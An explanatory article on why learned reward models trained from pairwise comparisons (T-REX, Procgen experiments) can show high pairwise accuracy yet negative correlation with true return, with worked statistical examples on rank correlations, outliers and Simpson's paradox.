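# Why a learned reward model can rank pairs well and still correlate negatively with the true reward

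## How a reward model is learned from comparisons and scored

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to what an agent does. Experimenters who train one on comparisons mostly judge it by pairwise accuracy, the share of compared pairs it orders correctly. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, 2020) found that a model can order pairs of short snippets fairly well and still produce whole-episode totals that have a strong negative correlation with the true score.

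In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step $t$ of an episode, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a frame of a video game, and takes an action $a_t$. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the full record of one episode, and a snippet is a short stretch of a trajectory (some papers write "clip" or "segment").

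The true reward $r$ is the function that defines the task, such as the points in a game. For many tasks nobody can write that function down; Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Researchers therefore develop their methods on games and simulated robots. There they know the true reward, can hide it from the learner, and can check afterwards how well the learned reward $\hat r$ stands in for it. Summing either one over a trajectory $\tau$ gives the true return and the learned return:

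$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(o_t, a_t), \qquad \hat R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

The same sums work for a snippet, with fewer terms.

### From comparisons to a reward

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences in small problems, often with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep networks, and most later work uses their loss. A person watches two snippets, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and in some domains they found comparing snippets easier than scoring them.

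To turn such judgements into a reward, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The chance that a person prefers snippet $\sigma^1$ to snippet $\sigma^2$ depends on the two summed learned rewards:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}$ gives the right-hand form, a logistic function of the difference between the sums. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

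Write $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the first snippet of a pair, and $\mu$ for the label. Training then adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy between the two, summed over all labelled pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, \mu \log p + (1 - \mu) \log (1 - p) \,\big]$$

The label is 1 if the person preferred the first snippet, 0 if they preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie. Pairs the person could not compare are excluded.

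In a constructed example, the learned rewards sum to 2 over one snippet and to 1 over the other. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the model gives the first snippet a probability of $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$. The pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss if the first snippet is labeled as preferred, and 1.31 if the second is. If the pair is labeled a tie, it adds 0.81. The minimum for a tie is 0.69, which the model reaches when it gives both snippets the same sum.

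When the label favours the first snippet in the example, the gradient of this loss pushes up the learned reward of every step in that snippet by the same amount, $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$, and pushes down the reward of every step in the other snippet by that amount. A single comparison therefore doesn't show which step led to the preference. The network can only learn to distinguish the steps by seeing them in many different snippets.

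People also sometimes pick the wrong snippet even when the better one is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which means replacing $\hat P$ with $0.9 \hat P + 0.05$ in the loss. Without this correction, one careless answer on an easy pair could produce a very large loss.

### Two kinds of snippet label

The loss takes the labels as given, and experimenters have obtained them in two quite different ways.

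One way to label a snippet pair is by what happens inside the snippets. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this for nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In most of their runs, a program called the "synthetic oracle" replaced the human. It added up the true reward within each 25-step snippet (about 1.7 seconds of play) and labeled the snippet with the higher total as preferred. Equal totals produced a tie, which is common in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and both snippets usually contain none. Apart from ties, these labels are as good as labels can be, because they reflect the true returns of the same snippets that the model scores.

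The other way is to rank whole trajectories and give each snippet the rank of the trajectory it came from. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which works this way. The resulting label can be wrong about the snippet. Suppose trajectory A earns 10 points in total and trajectory B earns 6, but a snippet from A contains no points and a snippet from B contains 2. The synthetic oracle ranks B's snippet higher, while T-REX ranks A's snippet higher because A earned more in total.

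Brown and colleagues called these labels noisy and "only weakly supervised". Random errors would mostly slow learning down. Systematic errors are more worrying because the network learns whatever visible feature separates snippets of better trajectories from snippets of worse ones, and that feature need not be the reward.

### T-REX and the appeal of a dozen demonstrations

T-REX starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor any reward values. To fit the reward, it repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a snippet of equal length from each (for Atari, a rule that becomes important later limits where the snippets may start). It then sums the network's outputs over each snippet and applies the loss above, using the label inherited from the demonstrations' ranking. Once the reward is learned, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm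 trains a new policy on it.

Comparing short snippets instead of whole trajectories provides many more training pairs. Twelve demonstrations allow only $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ comparisons of whole trajectories, which is very little for a network learning from raw pixels. But a trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different snippets of 50 steps, so one pair of trajectories yields over 900,000 snippet pairs. Brown and colleagues sampled 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long, for most Atari games, and 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets for their simulated robots. A person ranking twelve demonstrations makes at most 66 judgements, whereas the runs of Ibarz and colleagues that Brown's team used for comparison took 3,400 labels.

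T-REX mostly worked. Its policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout, but scored nothing in Hero. In the racing game Enduro, training on short snippets failed to produce a policy that scored any points, so the team used thinned-out versions of full trajectories instead. Makiievskyi and colleagues chose T-REX for its strong results and simple idea, but noted that it makes the training set much larger and the labels less accurate. It is easy to overestimate the evidence in 6,000 snippet pairs, which rest on only 66 judgements, because every pair from the same two trajectories repeats the same judgement.

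### Four scores for a learned reward

Pairwise accuracy is the simplest score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the preferred item has the higher learned score}}{\text{pairs compared}}$$

Random guessing scores 50%. The items compared can be snippets, trajectories or a language model's answers. The score requires only preferences, so experimenters can use it where no true reward exists. This is why benchmarks for language-model reward models use it, although *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that it often correlates poorly with how well a language model performs after training.

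The three correlation coefficients are computed from a true return $x_i$ and a learned return $y_i$ for each of $n$ trajectories. All three range from −1 to 1.

Pearson's coefficient, which *The Kernel Density Integral Transformation* (2023) dates to 1895, measures how nearly the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie on a straight line. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the means, and $\Delta x_i = x_i - \bar x$ and $\Delta y_i = y_i - \bar y$ for how far trajectory $i$ lies from them. Then

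$$r_P = \frac{\sum_i \Delta x_i \, \Delta y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta x_i^2 \; \sum_i \Delta y_i^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient, from 1904, is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks. It measures whether one quantity rises whenever the other does, along a straight line or a curve. Without ties, and with $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of trajectory $i$,

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

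Kendall's tau, from 1938, goes back to pairs. It is the share of pairs that both returns order alike minus the share that they order oppositely:

$$\tau_K = \frac{\text{pairs ordered alike} - \text{pairs ordered oppositely}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

These scores can disagree badly on the same data. Here are five constructed trajectories:

| Trajectory | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
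| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 9 |
| E | 10 | 0 |

The model orders A to D correctly but puts E, by far the best, last. It ranks six of the ten pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 60% and Kendall's tau is 0.2. Spearman's coefficient is 0, and Pearson's is −0.8.

The reason becomes clear from a formula that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, use to write all three coefficients as one. Each pair of trajectories $(i, j)$ gets a number $a_{ij}$ for the true returns and a number $b_{ij}$ for the learned ones, and

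$$\Gamma = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}}$$

This is Pearson's coefficient when computed from the differences $x_j - x_i$ and $y_j - y_i$, Spearman's when computed from differences of ranks, and Kendall's when computed from only the signs of the differences. Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, as accuracy does, while Pearson's weights each pair by how far apart the two trajectories' rewards are. In the table, the six correctly ranked pairs contribute 20 to the numerator of Pearson's coefficient and the four wrongly ranked pairs contribute −220.

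Xu and colleagues recommend the rank coefficients when only an ordering is available, when a monotone transformation has distorted the scale, or when the data contain a few outliers. In a simple example in *Statistical dependence* (2018), adding three outliers changed a Pearson correlation to −0.36. Pearson's coefficient is still useful, because an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes maximises an average, which depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving task with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% chance of a crash is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which beats staying parked. If the return for a crash is changed to −100, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but driving is worth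 −1 and the agent should stay parked.

Ties need some care, because many trajectories in games with rare points have equal true returns. Muslimani and colleagues use a version called tau-b. With $P$ pairs ordered alike, $Q$ ordered oppositely, $X_0$ tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ tied only in the human's judgement,

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

This measure, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, can also compare a learned reward with a true one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it that way on trajectories from training runs in three simulated-robot tasks. PEBBLE, an established method that learns from preferences, scored 0.88 on a running task, 0.47 on walking and 0.35 on standing up a humanoid. Another method, RbRL, scored −0.01 on the humanoid. So weak agreement over whole trajectories also appears with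 methods other than T-REX and in work after 2020.

Papers that report both accuracy and a correlation do not always compute them on the same pairs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which presents a reward model for robots, measures accuracy on pairs that may come from different trajectories, but measures Kendall's tau only on consecutive observations within one trajectory. The true rewards of consecutive observations are much closer together, and their order is harder to get right.

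A scatter plot of learned return against true return shows more than any of these numbers. Brown and colleagues drew one for every task, and Ibarz and colleagues drew two per game, one with rewards summed over 25 steps and one over 1,000. In Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found the reverse of this report's puzzle, a model that failed to rank many pairs but whose predicted reward correlated highly with the game score. Points in Enduro accrue continuously, so two very similar snippets can differ by a single point. The model could not tell many such pairs apart, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, but it had learned to recognise crashes and other large events.

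## The Procgen experiments that reported the mismatch

Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick worked together at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, an annual programme in which teams of early-career researchers carry out safety projects. They wanted to know whether reward learning generalises, meaning whether a reward model trained on some levels of a game still works on levels not used in training. They were not looking for a mismatch between accuracy and correlation.

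Atari games are a poor test of that because they repeat the same levels in the same order, so an agent may memorise them. The team therefore used Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program can generate an unlimited number of new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen and showed that agents need a wide variety of levels to train well.

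The team played the games themselves and picked four that differed in gameplay and rewards. In Coinrun the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. In Fruitbot it eats fruit and avoids other objects, such as eggs and ice cream, which reduce its score. Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in Bigfish a small fish grows by eating other fish.

### 2,000 demonstrations per game

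For each game, Makiievskyi and colleagues first trained an agent on the true reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and saved copies of its policy during training. To make a demonstration, they picked one of these copies at random and let it play one level. They made 2,000 demonstrations this way, each on a different level, ranging from clumsy to skilled. They used 1,500 for training and 500 for testing.

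The published T-REX code worked only with Atari games and simulated robots, so the team rewrote its core for Procgen. They trained reward models on 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations, drawn at random from the 1,500, with five random seeds for each size, making 45 reward models per game. The number of possible comparisons between whole trajectories ranged from 36 with nine demonstrations to 499,500 with 1,000. The team expected the larger sets to produce better models and the smallest to lead to overfitting, but their write-up does not include scores by size.

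In this design, unlike in the Atari experiments, each demonstration comes from a different level, so its total reward depends on the level as well as on the policy's skill. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the original CoinRun, describes levels that vary widely in difficulty. A demonstration from a weak policy on an easy level can therefore outrank one from a good policy on a hard level.

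The original CoinRun also gives a fixed reward for the coin and no other reward. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or has played 1,000 steps. If the Procgen version works the same way, a demonstration has only two possible true returns, and many pairs tie. For example, if 9 of 12 demonstrations reach the coin, only $9 \times 3 = 27$ of the 66 pairs have different true returns. The team does not explain how it ranked demonstrations with equal returns. With only two true returns, a negative Pearson correlation means that the failed demonstrations had higher learned returns, on average, than the successful ones.

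### What the team meant by accuracy

The team measured accuracy on pairs of snippets taken from two different demonstrations. The model was correct if it gave the higher score to the snippet from the demonstration with the larger total reward. They chose this measure because it matches how T-REX is trained. The draft includes a note to calculate accuracy on entire demonstrations too.

They also computed Pearson and Spearman correlations between the learned and the true reward. They don't state what they summed the rewards over, but it was presumably whole demonstrations. They tried to check further with EPIC, a measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that compares reward functions without training a policy, but could not get it to work with their code.

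Even the true reward can do badly on this kind of accuracy. Take a constructed Coinrun pair, in which one agent reaches the coin at step 200 and the other dies. A 50-step snippet from the successful demonstration can start at 151 places, and only the last of these includes the coin. In the other 150 cases both snippets contain no reward, and the true reward function can't tell them apart. If a tie counts as half a success, the true reward scores

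$$\frac{1}{151} \times 1 + \frac{150}{151} \times 0.5 \approx 50.3\%$$

which is barely better than guessing. A model that scores well above this on Coinrun must be using something other than the reward, such as how skilfully the agent moves or how far it has come. That information may be useful, but nothing guarantees that it adds up to the true return over an episode.

### Decent accuracy, erratic correlations and poor policies

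The scores convinced Makiievskyi and colleagues that their models had learned something. But despite "decent accuracy", they sometimes got "a mess of correlations, including highly negative ones" between the learned and true rewards. Their exploratory attempts to train new policies on the learned rewards gave very poor results.

The write-up is an unfinished draft with placeholders where the plots of accuracy and correlation should be, and it gives no correlation coefficients or accuracy figures. So we do not know how many of the runs had negative correlations, in which games, or whether "decent" accuracy means 60% or 90%. Makiievskyi and colleagues had written their own version of T-REX and did not rule out an error in the code. They listed a thorough check of it among the steps they had taken or planned. In the README, they mention a second reward-learning method but report no results for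 either method.

The draft is therefore good evidence that the mismatch can happen, but we can't infer much from it about how often it does. The repairs the team tried are the most useful part for someone with the same problem.

### Better labels helped a great deal

The team's most informative repair was to label pairs by the true rewards of the snippets themselves instead of the totals of the demonstrations they came from. The synthetic oracle of Ibarz and colleagues labels its pairs the same way. The models became much better in various games. The team acknowledged that using these labels is a form of cheating, because T-REX is meant to work without true rewards. But if a network can learn a good reward from the same games once the labels are right, the network and the images are probably not the main problem. An error in the code that both versions share is also less likely, though the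 code that assigns labels from the demonstrations' totals could still contain one.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with a different kind of labelling error. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they randomly swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, and T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Those errors were random and affected the ranking of whole trajectories. The Procgen team knew the true totals, so the mistakes in their labels came from inheritance and could be systematic.

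The team also considered whether procedural generation itself was the cause. They put Procgen levels into fixed sequences to imitate Atari games, but had no solid results when they wrote the draft.

### The missing penalties in Fruitbot

Even with the better labels, the learned reward still had one fault. The team plotted the cumulative learned reward for Fruitbot demonstrations against the true reward. Both rose when the agent ate fruit, but the learned reward did not fall when the agent hit something else and lost points. The model had apparently learned that fruit is good and everything else is neutral.

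A constructed example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that each fruit is worth 1 point and each other object costs 1 point, and that the model gives 1 for fruit and 0 for everything else. Agents that move around more pick up more of both:

| Demonstration | Fruit | Other objects | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
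| D | 10 | 12 | −2 | 10 |

The correlation between the two returns is −1, yet the same model ranks short snippets well. Suppose each snippet contains one fruit, one other object or nothing, all equally common, and we compare only snippets of different kinds, using their true rewards as labels. The model correctly ranks the fruit snippet above the other two, but it ties the empty snippet with the one containing the other object. Counting the tie as half correct, its accuracy is $2.5 / 3 \approx 83\%$. A single missing penalty can therefore produce both high pairwise accuracy and a negative correlation, though the draft doesn't establish that this happened in the team's runs.

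The team did not determine why the model missed the penalties. Their first idea was that trained agents avoid harmful objects, so the demonstrations contain few collisions to learn from. This did not satisfy them, because they had deliberately included poor demonstrations, and a fair number of those lost points. Adding more low-quality demonstrations in preliminary experiments did not help either. A coding error remains possible here too.

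### Why the absolute value hides the problem

Early on, the team tried replacing the predicted reward with its absolute value, and the very negative correlations went away. They later rightly dropped the trick because they saw little justification for it.

Taking the absolute value of the learned reward at every step can put demonstrations in the right order even when the model has learned nothing about the game. For example, a hypothetical model might give −0.1 to every step, whatever is on the screen. If one demonstration lasts 100 steps and earns 5 points, and another lasts 300 steps and earns 15, their learned returns are −10 and −30, so the better demonstration ranks lower. With absolute values, the returns become 10 and 30, and the order is correct only because the better demonstration is longer.

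Taking the absolute value of the rewards does harm when the model has learned something correct. If the model correctly gives −1 for hitting an egg in Fruitbot, the absolute value turns this into a reward of 1, the same as for fruit. It can also reverse correct comparisons. A model that gives two snippets −5 and −10 ranks the first higher, but after the change it ranks the second higher. Anyone who applies the absolute value to a finished model should therefore recompute the accuracy, even if the correlation improves.

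Still, taking the absolute value did reverse a strongly negative correlation, so many of the predictions must have been negative, and their sums must have been larger in magnitude for the better demonstrations. This suggests that some of the worst correlations came from the sign of the outputs rather than from a model that had learned to reward bad play. The draft does not include the predictions needed to check this.

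Brown and colleagues also passed the learned reward through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, before training their Atari policies. They did this to avoid problems of scale. Unlike the absolute value, a sigmoid keeps individual steps ranked in the same order. But it also makes every reward positive, so we can't tell from their policies' good scores whether the raw totals had the right sign.

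### The correlations in the T-REX paper

Brown and colleagues' scatter plots for T-REX show a much closer match between learned and true returns, even though they include some trajectories far better than any demonstration the model had seen. The match was close in five of the eight Atari games (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. Among the simulated robots, it was strong for HalfCheetah and Hopper and weaker for the four-legged Ant.

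They report no coefficients either, so readers can't compare the two projects' correlations numerically. They also rescaled the learned returns to the range of the true ones. This doesn't change a positive correlation, but it hides whether the original learned returns were positive or negative.

Brown and colleagues linked a strong correlation to a good policy, and most of their results fit, including those in Hero and Ant. The policy failed in Hero, and with the better of two sets of Ant demonstrations, it travelled a distance of about 7, against 55 for the best demonstration. Q\*bert is an exception. The learned reward predicted returns poorly there, yet the policy scored 32,346 points, against 800 for the best demonstration. It had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy, Coily, off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the model learned to assign higher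 rewards to long games that nobody clearly won or lost, but the policy still improved on the best demonstration, losing by 2 points on average instead of 6. A poor correlation is therefore a reason to doubt a learned reward, but it doesn't determine how well a policy trained on that reward will perform.

The two projects differ less than they first appear to. T-REX had weak correlations on three of eight Atari games, even though the games had repeating levels and it was not tested on new ones. The Procgen team made the task harder by testing on new levels, and they included a game with penalties and one with a single reward at the end. They came to suspect that T-REX had learned little more than to survive longer, which raises the score in many Atari games but not necessarily in Fruitbot.

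### Candidate causes

The draft leaves several explanations open, and more than one may be true of the same model:

- The accuracy and the correlation may measure different things, because the first uses snippets with inherited labels and the second uses totals.
- The labels may reward a model for recognising how late in the episode a snippet comes. The team's models did predict higher rewards for later steps.
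- Comparisons may leave a constant in the learned reward undetermined, which then adds up differently over short and long episodes.
- Small errors that rarely change the order of two snippets may accumulate over a trajectory.
- The labels may reflect something other than summed reward. This matters mainly with human labellers, whom the Procgen team did not use.
- The model may rely on features, such as a background, that go with the reward only in the training data.

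## Checking that accuracy and correlation measure the same things

The first explanation on that list is the easiest to test because it needs no new training. An experimenter can take the trajectories used to compute the correlation, form every possible pair, and count how often the trajectory with the higher true return also has the higher learned return. Accuracy and correlation then describe the same data, and simple algebra limits how far they can diverge.

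### What accuracy implies about rank correlations

Suppose that $n$ trajectories have no ties in either return. They form $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the model orders $C$ of these correctly, it orders $N - C$ wrongly, and its accuracy is $a = C/N$. Kendall's tau is then

$$\tau_K = \frac{C - (N - C)}{N} = 2a - 1$$

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6, and an accuracy of 50% corresponds to a tau of 0, so accuracy above 50% rules out a negative tau on the same pairs. An accuracy of 60% looks less impressive when converted, since it corresponds to a tau of only 0.2.

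Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) derive this identity for machine translation in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Researchers in that field have a very similar problem, because they score translations with automatic metrics and want to know how well the scores match human ratings. The organisers of the field's annual workshop have compared metrics with human ratings since 2007, using Spearman's coefficient at first, Pearson's from 2014 and pairwise accuracy from 2021. Much of the best evidence on how these measures go wrong comes from the workshop's data.

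In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) turned the same connection into a training loss for reward learning. For each labelled pair, they multiply the difference between the two learned returns by a constant and apply tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. As the constant grows, the result approaches 1 for each pair the model orders correctly and −1 for each pair it does not, so the average approaches $2a - 1$.

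Accuracy doesn't determine Spearman's coefficient, but it does limit it. Daniels proved in 1950 that $|3\tau_K - 2 r_S| \le 1$ in a population without ties, which gives

$$r_S \ge \frac{3\tau_K - 1}{2} = 3a - 2$$

*On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig, 2015) shows that no better lower limit on rho exists when tau is between 0 and 1. The limit rules out a negative Spearman coefficient when accuracy is above two thirds. At 60% accuracy the coefficient can fall to −0.2, and at 50% to −0.5.

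A short counting argument gives the limit for a finite test set. Number the trajectories from 1 to $n$ in order of true return, and let $D$ be the number of pairs that the model orders wrongly. Half of the sum $\sum d_i^2$ in Spearman's formula equals the sum of the distances $j - i$ over all wrong pairs $(i, j)$. If trajectory $k$ lies between $i$ and $j$, the model must also get $(i, k)$ or $(k, j)$ wrong, so these three trajectories contain at least two wrong pairs. Each wrong pair belongs to $n - 2$ triples, which means that there are at most $D(n-2)/2$ triples of this kind. The distances therefore add up to at most $D + D(n-2)/2 = nD/2$, and Spearman's formula gives

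$$r_S \ge 1 - \frac{3n(1 - a)}{n + 1}$$

The five trajectories A to E in the first section reach this limit. Their accuracy is 60%, and their Spearman coefficient is 0, the lowest possible for five trajectories at that accuracy.

A strongly negative Spearman coefficient $r_S$ requires a very low accuracy $a$. Schreyer and colleagues also discuss a 1951 inequality by Durbin and Stuart, which can be written as $r_S \ge 2a^2 - 1$. In a large test set, the coefficient can be −0.8 only if the model orders at most 32% of the trajectory pairs correctly.

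Ties make the correlation harder to calculate but rarely affect its sign. The numerator in all the standard versions of tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, so tau is negative only if the wrong pairs outnumber the correct ones. Accuracy falls below 50% under the same condition, if the experimenter leaves out pairs with equal true returns and counts a tie in the learned returns as half correct. If every trajectory has one of only two true returns, as may be the case in Coinrun, Spearman's coefficient has the same sign as tau.

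The exception to the rule about signs is an accuracy that gives full credit for predicting a tie. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) recommends such a score for translation, where up to 53% of the pairs it studied had equal human scores. In its example, six items have human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gets everything right except the order of the last two, and another scores the items 0 to 5 and so misses all six ties. Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, while the accuracy that credits ties is 93% for the first and 60% for the second. That is a good reason to use this accuracy, but it can exceed 50% while tau-b is negative. In a constructed case where 60% of pairs tie in both returns and the model gets all the others wrong, its accuracy is 60% and its tau-b is −1. A neural network seldom gives two trajectories exactly the same total, so this should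 happen only if someone rounds the learned returns.

Now suppose that a reward model has 75% accuracy and a Spearman coefficient of −0.6. No single set of trajectories can produce both numbers, so the experimenter must have changed something between the two calculations:

- the items, such as snippets for the accuracy and whole trajectories for the correlation
- the labels, if a snippet inherits its rank from a trajectory
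- the choice of pairs
- the population, such as training levels for one score and test levels for the other

Results can depend heavily on which items the model ranks. The constructed Fruitbot model in the previous section had 83% accuracy on snippets but ordered none of the six pairs of whole demonstrations correctly. Makiievskyi and colleagues also measured accuracy on snippets. If they computed their correlations on whole demonstrations, a negative Spearman coefficient is consistent with good accuracy on snippets. It would mean that this good performance did not carry over to totals, and the explanation would have to lie in the step from snippets to totals.

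### One trajectory can make Pearson's coefficient negative

Pearson's coefficient can be negative even when the model ranks most pairs correctly. In a constructed example, ten trajectories have true returns of 1 to 10. The model predicts the first nine returns exactly but gives the best trajectory −50. It ranks 9 of the 45 pairs incorrectly, so its accuracy is 80% and Kendall's tau is 0.6. Spearman's coefficient is 0.45, and Pearson's is −0.39.

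The numerator of Pearson's coefficient shows where the negative sign comes from. Write $S$ for the sum of $(x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)$ over some set of trajectories. Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, splits the covariance of two merged groups into a part from within each group and a part from the distance between their means. For groups of $n$ and $m$ trajectories, this amounts to

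$$S_{\text{all}} = S_1 + S_2 + \frac{nm}{n+m}(\bar x_1 - \bar x_2)(\bar y_1 - \bar y_2)$$

A single outlier can be treated as a group of one. The nine good trajectories have an $S$ of 60 and a mean of 5 on both returns. The tenth has an $S$ of 0, but the last term is $\frac{9}{10}(5 - 10)(5 + 50) = -247.5$. This is about four times as large in magnitude as the $S$ of the other nine, so the total is −187.5.

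Lowering the −50 further makes the correlation only slightly more negative, because with evenly spaced true returns, this one mistake can't push Pearson's coefficient below −0.52. The coefficient can approach −1 only if the trajectory is also an outlier in its true return, like trajectory E in the first section. This can happen even in a very large test set. If one of 500 trajectories is far better than the rest but the model scores it far below them, the model misorders 499 of 124,750 pairs. Its accuracy is still 99.6%, while Pearson's coefficient can be almost −1.

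Translation metrics have produced real cases of this. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the source sentence instead of with a human translation. Across 12 English–Russian translation systems, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was −0.77. It had given one poor system a very high score, and without that system the correlation was 0.13. For Gujarati–English, removing one of 11 systems changed the correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

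Outliers can also inflate a metric's correlation. For English–German, YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 over 22 systems, but −0.01 after Mathur and colleagues removed two very bad ones. The metric could separate those two from the rest but apparently couldn't rank the others. A reward model tested on a few disastrous episodes and many ordinary ones could get a high correlation in the same way.

Mathur and colleagues identify outliers using the median, because outliers distort the mean and standard deviation. They measure each human score's distance from the median in units of 1.483 times the median of all these distances, and count a system as an outlier if its score is more than 2.5 units away. By this rule, the true returns in the constructed example contain no outliers, since 10 is only 1.2 units from the median. Among the learned returns, −50 is an outlier because it is almost 15 units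 away.

An outlier in the true return is an unusually good or bad episode, and an experimenter may reasonably want to know how the model does without it. If only the learned return is extreme, the model is seriously wrong about that episode. Mathur and colleagues search for outliers only in the human scores because a point that stands out because the metric scored it wrongly is evidence about the metric. It would be wrong to delete the tenth trajectory and report a correlation of 1, since an agent trained on this reward would learn to avoid the best behaviour in the test set.

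Spearman's coefficient limits the effect of one outlier, but not of many. Saccenti added outliers to 100 simulated observations with almost no correlation. One outlier barely changed Spearman's coefficient, however far away it was, but adding more raised it toward Pearson's. In the simulations in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, outliers made both coefficients far too high or too low, depending on where they were. Versions of the coefficients that first remove outliers did well there, but on normally distributed data they had up to 23% less power to detect a real correlation. Reporting both coefficients with a scatter plot takes little extra work. If Pearson's is negative and Spearman's is clearly positive, the next step is to watch the few trajectories responsible.

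### Mixing groups of trajectories

A model can also be right about large differences and wrong about small ones. In another constructed example, half the test trajectories come from novices and half from experts, and every expert earns more than every novice. The model correctly orders every pair of one novice and one expert, but only 25% of the pairs within each group. In a large test set, about half of all pairs are mixed, so the accuracy is

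$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%$$

Tau is 0.25 over all trajectories and −0.5 among the experts. If an experimenter measures accuracy on all trajectories but plots the returns of only the best agents, the two results will seem to contradict each other. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up.

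The choice of pairs can raise the accuracy further. On mixed pairs alone, this model scores 100%. Test sets often overrepresent such pairs, because people judge large differences more reliably. Deutsch and colleagues report that the translation workshop for some years used only pairs with a large gap between their human scores. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but the accuracy is then a poor measure of how well the model ranks close pairs, which are the ones that matter when an agent is already fairly good.

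Simpson's paradox also works in the other direction, and this version looks more like the puzzle. Here a constructed model compares agents correctly within each of two game levels, but gives a large bonus to everything on the hard level:

| Level | True returns | Learned returns |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 |

If the experimenter compares agents only on the same level, accuracy is 100%. Over all six trajectories, however, Pearson's coefficient is $-146/154 \approx -0.95$, and Spearman's is −0.54. Each level contributes 2 to the numerator of Pearson's coefficient, and the distance between the levels contributes $\frac{9}{6} \times 10 \times (-10) = -150$. Accuracy over all 15 pairs is only 40%, so computing it on the same pairs as the correlation reveals the problem.

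Makiievskyi and colleagues can't have had this exact problem, because each of their demonstrations came from a different level, so every comparison was between two levels. The problem is more likely when an experimenter runs several policies on each level, or gives labellers pairs with the same starting position.

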